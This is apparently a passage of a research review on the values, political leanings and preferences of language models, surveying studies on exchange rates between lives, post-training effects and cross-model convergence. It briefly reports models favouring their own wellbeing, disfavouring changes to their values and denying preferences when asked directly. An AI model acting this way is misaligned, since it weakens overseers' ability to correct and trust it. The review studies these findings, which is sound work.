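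The subjects also differ, and a model can rate divorce as justifiable and still describe a dissident coldly. The Chinese government requires models to reflect "socialist core values", and a developer might comply by controlling what its model writes about Chinese politics without changing its answers about casual sex. Those answers may come from training data with a lot of English, from American training methods that stress avoiding harm, or from the outputs of American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on such outputs. The researchers offer these causes as speculation.

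### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent provide a better test of when national preferences appear by comparing seven small base models with the chat versions made by the same companies. Each model read about a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that always siding with the defender or picking the first option wouldn't count as a national preference.

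The answers are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China as a base model and +2.91 as a chat model, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland.

| Developer | Country | Change after post-training | Chat model's score on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | +3.06 | +2.91 |
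| Zhipu (GLM) | China | +1.36 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan | China | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | China | −0.25 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved against China, so six of the seven moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. GLM's result, one of the six, is also doubtful because its base model behaved as if it had already had some post-training.

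A model that moves against China doesn't necessarily favour its own country. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only in French (+0.45). The English figure is unreliable because the model assigned just 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

Even Qwen's preference depended on the format. When it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its final choices favoured China and the other country about equally often. The underlying probabilities still leaned toward China, but much less (+0.84).

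The title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, therefore overstates the evidence. Post-training clearly changed how Qwen answered this test. But as the metaphor experiment showed, a base model can have preferences that a plain prompt doesn't reveal, and Bladon and Bent concede that they can't rule this out. They added a neutral opening to the base model's prompt, which made little difference, but the opening didn't sound like an assistant. Repeating the test with "Sure! Happy to help." as the opening would be easy and informative.

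Alibaba may also not have intended the change in Qwen, since training for helpfulness or safety could shift national preferences as a side effect. To isolate the effect of a developer's choices, researchers could compare models that different organisations made from the same base, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. These two share a pretraining corpus, so any consistent difference in their values must have arisen after pretraining.

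### Default and prompted values inside a model

All these experiments infer values from models' answers. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internals of several open models to test whether a value a model shows by default works the same way as one it adopts on request.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once with no special instructions and once with instructions to prioritize a value such as tradition. Another model judged which answers expressed the value. For each condition, they calculated

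value vector = average activations when the answer expresses the value − average activations when it doesn't.

Adding such a vector to a model's activations made the model express the value more, and vectors from English text also worked in other languages. The default and prompted vectors for the same value overlapped only partly. The part unique to the default vector made the model's wording more varied, while the part unique to the prompted vector made the model more obedient in general, even in translation and in attempts to get it to break its safety rules.

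So telling a model to value tradition strengthens both whatever produces its default answers and its tendency to follow instructions. A test that assigns a model a Chinese or conservative character partly measures how readily the model follows instructions, and may poorly predict what it would tell a user who gave no such instruction.

The default vectors may partly represent topics as well as values, because a model without instructions is more likely to mention tradition when the question is about weddings or religion. Han and colleagues average over thousands of questions, which removes the quirks of individual questions but not a topic that regularly accompanies a value. They also studied only finished assistants. Looking for the same vectors in a base model, and again after each step of post-training, would show whether the default values were there before post-training.

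## Do more capable models have more settled preferences?

Training gives a model preferences on many questions, but those preferences may not be consistent. A model might favour growth over stability in one question and the reverse in another. If its choices are consistent, a single ranking can summarize them and predict choices that nobody has tested. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models make more consistent choices, and concluded that value systems have already emerged in language models. Later experiments support the finding about consistency more than the conclusion about value systems.

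### 500 outcomes, two at a time

The study used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". The researchers showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that had similar scores or few comparisons so far.

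A model's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the model prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

Suppose the nurse can take the city job, move to a nearer hospital or stay where she is. A model might prefer the city job to the nearer hospital, the nearer hospital to staying, and staying to the city job. This is a preference cycle. No set of numbers can represent it, because each option would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than the first. A model that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

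A model's answers also vary between runs, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a number that fluctuates around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance (how much it fluctuates), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula becomes Φ(1/1), which is about 84%. The researchers fitted an average and a variance to every outcome, then checked whether these numbers predicted choices left out of the fitting.

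### What changed with capability

The study measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These are the main trends:

| Property | Test | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How firmly a model favours one outcome, whatever the order | Higher |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | Lower, under 1% in the largest models |
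| Fit | How well the utilities predict unused choices | Better |
| Gambles | Whether a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its possible results | Closer match |
| Free-form choices | How often an open answer names the highest-utility option | More often, over 60% in the largest models |
| Similarity | How closely the utilities of different models agree | Closer |

The free-form test is the most interesting of these because the model wasn't limited to answering "A" or "B". In one question, a model had to say which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The researchers separately estimated its utility for saving each painting. A match between the two is good evidence that the model answers consistently when asked in different ways. It is weaker evidence that utilities guide what the model does, since both methods used hypothetical choices.

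Mazeika and colleagues call the growing similarity between models "utility convergence" and suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes it. The models also ranked 150 US policies similarly. The researchers compared the models with American politicians, but they used Llama 3.3 to simulate the politicians, so the comparison depends on one model's predictions of what each politician would choose.

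Some of the rise in coherence probably comes from better reading comprehension. A small model that misunderstands half the descriptions will often contradict itself, whether or not it has preferences. Many of the comparisons also have an obvious answer. One outcome on the list is an asteroid devastating the Earth, which anyone who knows what people generally want can rank below a free kayak. A capable model could therefore be very consistent just by knowing what most people would choose.

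To look for evidence against such a shallow explanation, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts an outcome's utility from a model's activations. It worked better in larger models. The models therefore seem to represent something like an outcome's value internally. But the formula could be detecting how good people would consider the outcome, which a model can represent without preferring that outcome.

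"Settled" can also mean resistant to change. The researchers added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models ranked the bigger reversals lower. The researchers interpret this as the models being less willing to have their values changed, but say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. The low rankings may also follow from the original preference, because a model that ranks curing a disease far above receiving a horse would probably rank later having the opposite priority as a bad outcome.

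### Exchange rates between lives

The most startling results concern how models trade one group's lives against another's. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving different numbers of people from terminal illness, then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. On this curve, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Suppose two countries both have a slope (a) of 1, and the first country's intercept (b) is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. Saving one person from the first country then has the same utility as saving ten from the second, because ln 10 makes up the difference exactly. The exchange rate is ten to one.

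By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

A rate of ten to one can come from strong favouritism, or from mild favouritism in a model whose choices depend little on how many people survive. The rate depends on the slope as well as the intercepts, and such a model has a shallow slope. With a slope of 0.2, an intercept difference of only 0.46 gives a ten-to-one rate. If the variances were 0.5 each, that model would choose the favoured country just 68% of the time when the numbers were equal.

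The wording matters too, because the question asks which state of the world a model would prefer and doesn't say that choosing one group means the other dies. One critic argued that models may be judging which option would be better news. News that doctors had cured 500 Americans of malaria, for example, would be partly bad, because it would mean malaria had spread in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing American lives less.

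The critic reran the experiments with the released code, then reworded the question so that each option also specified who would die. With the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. With the new wording, the rate was 1.7. The rate for atheists and Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The groups stayed in the same order, but the preferences were much weaker. The claim about selfishness also looked doubtful, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranked benefits to "you" far above benefits to "you" described as an AI assistant, which suggests it may have been answering as a person would.

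The paper's first author replied that the researchers had meant to compare pieces of news, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original question had changed the rates very little. But he reported that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to one, and he agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function. These concessions matter a lot because many chatbots now reason before they answer, so the alarming rates may apply only to quick, one-letter replies.

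### Can a forced choice create a preference?

A model must pick a letter even when it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues answer the simplest version of this worry well. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000, so "A" seems to have been its way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted this way predicted other choices better.

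They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

*Randomness, Not Representation* reports much less stability. The researchers gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* study with an option to express indifference, that study's main findings did not replicate.

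The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on easy comparisons, such as a large sum of money against a small one, and rewording won't change those. Answers to close comparisons, such as saving someone from one country or another, can change considerably with little effect on the correlation. A neutral option also changes more than the wording, as Mahajan and colleagues found with value dilemmas.

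A forced choice can still reveal a tendency that a neutral answer hides. Suppose a model says it is indifferent between two countries when that answer is allowed, but picks the same one 60% of the time when it has to choose. This tendency is real, and it could matter if the model had to allocate scarce medicine, though much less if it could ask a person to decide.

### Consistent order, inconsistent amounts

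Even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent amounts, such as exchange rates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested amounts directly by having six models estimate what a traveller or tenant with stated preferences would pay.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $260 for another, and the fares are $200 and $180. The first flight is worth $100 more than its fare and the second $80 more, so a $20 discount on the second should make them equally attractive. If the model suggests $50 when asked directly for that discount, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

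The researchers asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. All six models failed the consistency test. The two ways of estimating a difference gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Occasionally they differed on which offer the model preferred, most often for Claude Opus 4.8 (6 of 48 comparisons).

More capable models seem to answer somewhat more consistently. For apartments and hotels, the best-fitting values were closer to the answers of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than to those of the three open models. But for hotels, the average gap was still about 19% or 20% of the price for Claude, Gemini and GPT. The models were estimating a customer's preferences rather than expressing their own, and people also give inconsistent prices when the question changes. Ford and colleagues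 did not test people, so the models may be no less consistent than people are.

### Training a model to agree with an assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue and try to agree. The model played citizens with profiles from US census data and a randomly assigned political party, and six of these citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes.

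On questions left out of the training, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political position also became visibly less lopsided. In free-form answers, it chose its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training. The training therefore mostly preserved the already weak link between the model's utilities and its free-form answers.

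This result is promising for anyone who wants to adjust a model's preferences, but it is limited. The 12,746 questions came from only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions. The test therefore mostly combined familiar outcomes in new pairs. The simulated citizens also voted without discussing anything, and no real citizens checked whether the votes resembled theirs.

### Would a model work harder for something it prefers?

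Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models put effort into getting what they prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies and saving the lives of different animals or of people of different religions or nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the orderly preferences replicated.

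The rankings look less alarming than GPT-4o's exchange rates. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes involving religion each saved 1,000 people, and the three lowest each saved one. DeepSeek gave almost the same utility to saving one Christian (−2.57) as to saving one atheist (−2.61), while saving 1,000 Christians scored +2.49. These figures imply an exchange rate between Christians and atheists close to one to one. The models did show clear preferences on policy, and five of the seven ranked a national abortion ban last.

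Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of work: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

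To check that the judges could detect a difference in effort, the researchers also varied the prompt more directly. The table's last column excludes ties and gives the 95% range in brackets.

| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
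| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none. Consistent with this, more than half of the comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes ended in ties.

Several simple explanations for this result fail. Asking the models for more effort worked, so they were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce more wins, so the gaps don't seem to have been too small. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily up to that point. Letting the models reason first made no difference on essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

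The judges partly rewarded length, and models wrote longer texts when the prompt asked for effort (incident reports grew by 66 words on average). Some of the work rated better in this experiment may therefore only have been longer. This doesn't support the idea that preferences motivate models, because preferred outcomes barely changed the length either.

So a consistent ranking doesn't by itself show that a model wants what it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman go further, suggesting that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports them on effort, but a model can give slanted advice without any motivation to do so. If someone asks which of two charities deserves a donation, the model can answer directly from its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals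 but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

When winning would pay for something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, even after the researchers removed refusals. This shows that a consequence mentioned in the prompt can affect how well a model works. The effect may come from safety training, because the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. But the same training may encourage equally good work for every acceptable cause, much as a good translator works equally hard for clients whatever their politics.

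The experiment did not include the strongest models of 2026, so it can't rule out that preferences begin to motivate models at higher capability.

Games provide another test of whether models' preferences carry over to other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers on standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the tests than in the games, and for the environment this was true of every model. Perhaps models take the task to be winning in a game and being considerate in a preference test.

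### Ranking people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Utility Engineering* researchers worked, now uses a similar method to track newer models. Its *AI Values Dashboard* shows how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rank prominent people, companies and countries, as well as sports and Pokémon.

The questions are more concrete than "which state of the world would you prefer?" Given two people, a model chooses which it would rather work for, which it would rather see gain influence, which it trusts more to do the right thing, and which it cares about more, with a brief reason before each choice. Every pair appears once in each order, and the program drops refusals.

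The program then scores the choices like chess results. A name with a 400-point lead over another beats it about 91% of the time. As with the models' picks of election candidates, the scores show how reliably one name beats another but not how strongly the model prefers it.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report clear differences in whom the models say they favour, trust and want to see succeed. Some of these differences may reflect facts, such as a company's record of fraud, as much as values. The models must also answer without a neutral option or extended reasoning, the two conditions that seemed to exaggerate the earlier exchange rates.

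The dashboard would be more informative if its rankings predicted the advice a model gives. To test this, researchers could write identical job offers from two hospital companies that the model ranks far apart, ask it which offer a nurse should accept, then swap the company names and ask again.

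## Do leanings grow, shrink or converge as models improve?

In the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues studied, more capable models had more consistent preferences, and their preferences were more similar to one another. This doesn't establish how leanings on disputed subjects change as models improve. If a current chatbot nudges a nurse toward a city job, its successor might do so more strongly, more weakly, more consistently, or in the same way as every rival chatbot.

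The evidence is strongest that leanings become more consistent as models improve. There is moderate evidence that they become more similar across models, but it comes mostly from tasks that have little to do with values. There is no good evidence that leanings in general become stronger or weaker.

### What changes when a model improves

A "better" model can have more parameters, higher benchmark scores, a later release date or more thorough post-training. All four usually change at once. Llama 3 comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and comparing them mainly shows the effect of size and the capability it brings. Comparing Llama 2 with a Llama 3 model of the same size shows the combined effect of a new corpus, new post-training and greater capability.

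Capability is the hardest of the four to isolate because developers can only raise it indirectly, such as by adding parameters or training for longer, and each method might affect values in its own way. Developers could separate capability from size by training a small model for a long time and a large one briefly, on text from the same corpus, so that both reach the same benchmark score, and giving both the same post-training. The two models should lean equally if leanings depend on capability, and differently if they depend on size. The studies below compare models that companies had already released, so none of them can separate the two this cleanly.

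### Larger models look more left-wing

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested a handful of open models on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire like Smartvote. The models answered yes, neutral or no, in German and in English. Each answer scored 1 point of agreement with a party if it matched the party's answer, 0.5 if it was one step away and 0 if it was the opposite.

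The researchers then divided the seats of an imaginary parliament according to each model's agreement with the parties, and averaged the parties' positions. From left to right, these were −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the AfD. Suppose a model's agreement with the five parties is 70%, 65%, 70%, 45% and 35%, and seats are proportional to agreement. Its position is

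(−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 22.5 + 35) / 285 ≈ −0.16,

or 16% to the left.

The average leftward lean grew with model size, from 9% in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 14% in those with 32 billion and 22% in larger ones. The newer Llama 3 models were about 3 points farther left than Llama 2 models of similar size, which is no bigger than the effect of language, since translating the statements shifted a model's score by 3.5 points on average.

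The trend with size is clear in these models, but very few were tested, and only Llama 2 and Llama 3 allowed a comparison within one family. The 32-billion-parameter group consisted of reasoning models from other developers. The political scale also follows the seating in the chamber, which oddly puts the Greens in the exact centre.

Neutral or random answers are about equally far from every party, so they pull a model's score toward zero. A small model that doesn't understand the statements would look moderate.

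Another test measures bias without asking models for their opinions. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and had seven models label the sentiment toward each politician. A sentence about someone who helped to solve a conflict despite limited means should get the same label whoever is named, so any effect of the name is an error rather than a difference in values.

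The models' outputs were generally more favourable to politicians on the left and in the centre than to those on the right and far right. The gaps were wider, and more consistent across six languages, in the Qwen and Llama models with about 70 billion parameters than in their smaller versions. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3 8B had no significant bias against far-right politicians, but Llama 3 70B did.

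Differences in knowledge could partly explain this. A model can't treat a politician as far-right unless it knows who he is, and larger models probably recognise more names. Repeating the comparison with only the politicians the small models can identify would test this.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a follow-up with 16 models, also reports that bias grows with scale. Its bias score measures a name's effect in standard deviations relative to all the other names in the same sentence, averaged over about 1,000 sentences per task. A model that reacts very slightly to a name but always in the same direction can score higher than one that reacts strongly but erratically. Growth in this score may therefore reflect greater consistency more than stronger reactions.

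### Guessing looks like moderation

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to four Gemma 3 models and four Qwen 3 models of increasing size, varying the language, wording and order of options in 300 combinations. They balanced the option orders so that a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score exactly at the centre on average. In the standard order alone, a model that always picked the first option would get a social score of +4.36, well into the authoritarian half.

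To distinguish guessing from moderation, the researchers counted how often a model's most likely answer to an economic statement was on the left, and how often it was one of the two "strongly" options. Guessing would give 50% for both.

| Model | Economic answers on the left | "Strongly" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 67% |

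The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre even though it usually chose a "strongly" option, because it did so as often on the right as on the left. The largest Gemma model gave left-wing answers to about 13 of the 18 economic statements and used the strong options less. In both families, the share of left-wing answers rose with every step in size, but the share of strong answers followed no common trend.

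This is the best evidence for separating consistency from strength. A model's measured lean can grow even when its underlying lean stays the same. Suppose every model in a family takes the left-wing side on 80% of the statements it understands and answers the rest at random. A model that understands a third of the statements will give left-wing answers 60% of the time, and one that understands two thirds will do so 70% of the time, so the measured lean doubles from 10 points above chance to 20. It's unclear whether this describes Gemma, because a model that only answers at random has no underlying lean to compare with a larger model's.

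Broader values show a similar pattern. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, had 27 models rate how closely replies to real requests matched their "own thoughts". Within a family, larger models clearly preferred replies associated with some values, while smaller ones gave all ten values similar scores. Similar scores might mean a model weighs the values equally, or that it can't tell the replies apart.

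### Why size predicted nothing in a bigger sample

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 43 models in *Beyond Partisan Leaning* and found no significant effect of size, openness or release date on political orientation. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but the newest model in it dates from September 2024.

The models answered American survey questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, ten times each. The researchers classified the answers as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated

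score = (Democratic share − Republican share) × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3).

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, from 0 when they all fall in one category to log₂ 3 when they are split evenly across the three. A model whose answers are 60% Democratic, 20% Republican and 20% neutral gets an overall score of 0.05, while one with 80%, 10% and 10% gets 0.29.

The second score is more than five times the first, but the analysis would have counted both as centre-left because it sorted models into three groups (below 0, from 0 to 0.4, and above 0.4). The researchers also knew the sizes of only the open models, so the test of size could include at most 30 models.

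Differences between families would also have obscured an effect of size. Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters had the two most Republican scores in the sample, −0.37 and −0.39. InternLM's 20-billion-parameter model, which is between them in size, had the most Democratic score possible, 1.00.

So the conflict with Exler and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Parameter count alone doesn't predict a model's politics, because the developer's other choices matter more, but enlarging a particular model may still make its answers lean more consistently.

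Even within one model family, whether larger models lean further left or right can depend on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on summarising equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. The larger Gemma 3 models wrote more right-leaning summaries than the smallest one, whereas larger Gemma 3 models gave more left-wing answers in the test by Debevc and colleagues. Llama 3 changed little with size, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 models leaned left the most. The study counts a model as unbiased if a third of its summaries lean left, a third lean right and a third are centrist. That standard is questionable, since a good summary of balanced articles should itself be balanced, but the comparisons between sizes don't depend on it.

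Results for the newest models are also mixed. GPT-5.6 is to the left of GPT-4o on the Political Compass. But in its own test, OpenAI found less bias in GPT-5 than in its predecessors, and GPT-5.2 has a smaller economic accuracy gap than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.5 was far more one-sided than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Washington Post test that The Decoder summarised, so capability alone doesn't seem to determine how balanced an answer is.

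### Choosing the same sentences

Models might become more alike without developing stronger leanings. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) measured similarity in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, using 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of each document by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth. They compared these with an equal number of sentences that readers had highlighted.

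Two people may pick the same sentence just because it is long or near the beginning. The researchers therefore calculated

agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences each one picked,

where the expected number comes from swapping each sentence for others of similar position and length. In the median document, each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of these when chance predicted 5.9, for a score of about 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1 when chance predicted 3.5, for a score of 0.04.

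| Pair | Agreement | Sentences shared beyond chance, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Two 2024 models | 0.056 | 0.8 |
| Two 2026 models | 0.178 | 2.5 |
| A 2024 model and a reader | 0.013 | 0.2 |
| A 2026 model and a reader | 0.037 | 0.5 |
| Two readers | 0.040 | 0.6 |

Models' agreement with readers rose nearly as fast as their agreement with each other, but it stopped at about the level of agreement among readers. No model clearly exceeded that level, and there was little room to do so, because even the combined choices of six readers had an agreement of only 0.056 with another reader's choices.

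Release date alone can't explain the rise between 2024 and 2026. None of the five 2024 models was a frontier model and four were open, whereas three of the six 2026 models were frontier models and five were closed. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe later added four GPT models released within a few months of each other, agreement didn't rise steadily with release date.

The method also accounts for part of the gap between models and readers. Models ranked every sentence, so the researchers could take their strongest choices. When readers highlighted too many sentences, the researchers had to pick from them at random. Picking at random from the models' choices as well halved the gap, from 0.163 to 0.082. The models had also been given a shared instruction, while the readers had been given none.

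Most importantly, models that choose the same sentences can still express different values. Two models could both mark the main result of a rent control study as important, yet give different answers about whether a city should adopt rent control.

### The same tree and the same word

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of American students in an older survey named oak first. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

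Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. An answer's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the share of the other models' answers that match it. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4.

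Among the six largest model lines, later releases were slightly more conventional, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprise. The correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant when Parikh compared small models and flagships separately. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more conventional over time. Claude did too until Opus 4.5, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 had surprise scores of 1.67 and 1.98.

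The census is especially useful for separating the effects of post-training from those of other factors. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 5.88 to 2.44, and all later training lowered it only to 2.15. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base scored 1.61 and 3.23, and the later one was less conventional. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in 25 models, with no change to their weights, raised their average from 1.54 to 2.10.

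Asking for a virtue, the prompt most closely related to values, produced some of the least agreement among the models. They gave the most common answer, honesty, only 23% of the time. Prompts such as naming a tree don't measure values.

### Are the values themselves converging?

Zhang and colleagues compared models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They report that clusters of answers became tighter over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama, and they describe a "crystallization" of values, in which more capable models settle into a tight and stable profile.

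Their figures only partly support this. The average spread of a model's answers was wider for closed frontier models (0.159) than for the smaller open ones (0.110). Claude Opus 4.6 (0.480) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.453) had the widest spreads. The generational comparison for GPT starts with GPT-2, a base model from 2019 that could hardly answer a survey. From GPT-3.5 onward, the spread does not shrink steadily: it was 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5.

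A model with a tight profile can still differ from other models. ByteDance's Doubao was 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505, so the two must be at least 0.97 apart. The average distance between people in the paper is 0.527, so it is hard to say that these two models share one set of values.

There is better evidence that profiles shift between releases. GPT-4o's three highest values were stimulation, universalism and achievement, while GPT-5's were stimulation, hedonism and universalism. Post-training brought Qwen closer to the human reference point but moved early Llama models in a considerably different direction.

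Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models are similar in their political writing, in *Clash of Languages*. They had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. On average, each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. When the models treated the two sides unequally, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, they all did so in the same direction.

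This shows that current models share some political tendencies, but we would need the same test on older models to know whether they are converging. Similarly, Barmettler cites a study in which models agreed more than 75% with left-wing parties on Germany's 2025 questionnaire, but this result comes from a single election.

### Do better models judge evidence differently?

Less is known about how preferences about evidence change as models improve. Parikh cites work by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested were less epistemically diverse than a web search. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as capability rises. Neither result shows whether better models trust the right sources. In the experiment on recommending papers, a mild instruction to ignore prestige made three frontier models more sensitive to it, so greater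 capability doesn't seem to remove this kind of bias automatically.

A fairer test would be to run the experiment with conflicting tables on Gemma or Qwen models of increasing size and check whether repeating a table influences the larger models less.

Shared errors would matter to the nurse even if each chatbot became more accurate. If three chatbots tell her that the tea is safe with her patient's tablets, she may treat their answers as three separate opinions, but they amount to little more than one if all three chatbots relied on the same mistaken page.
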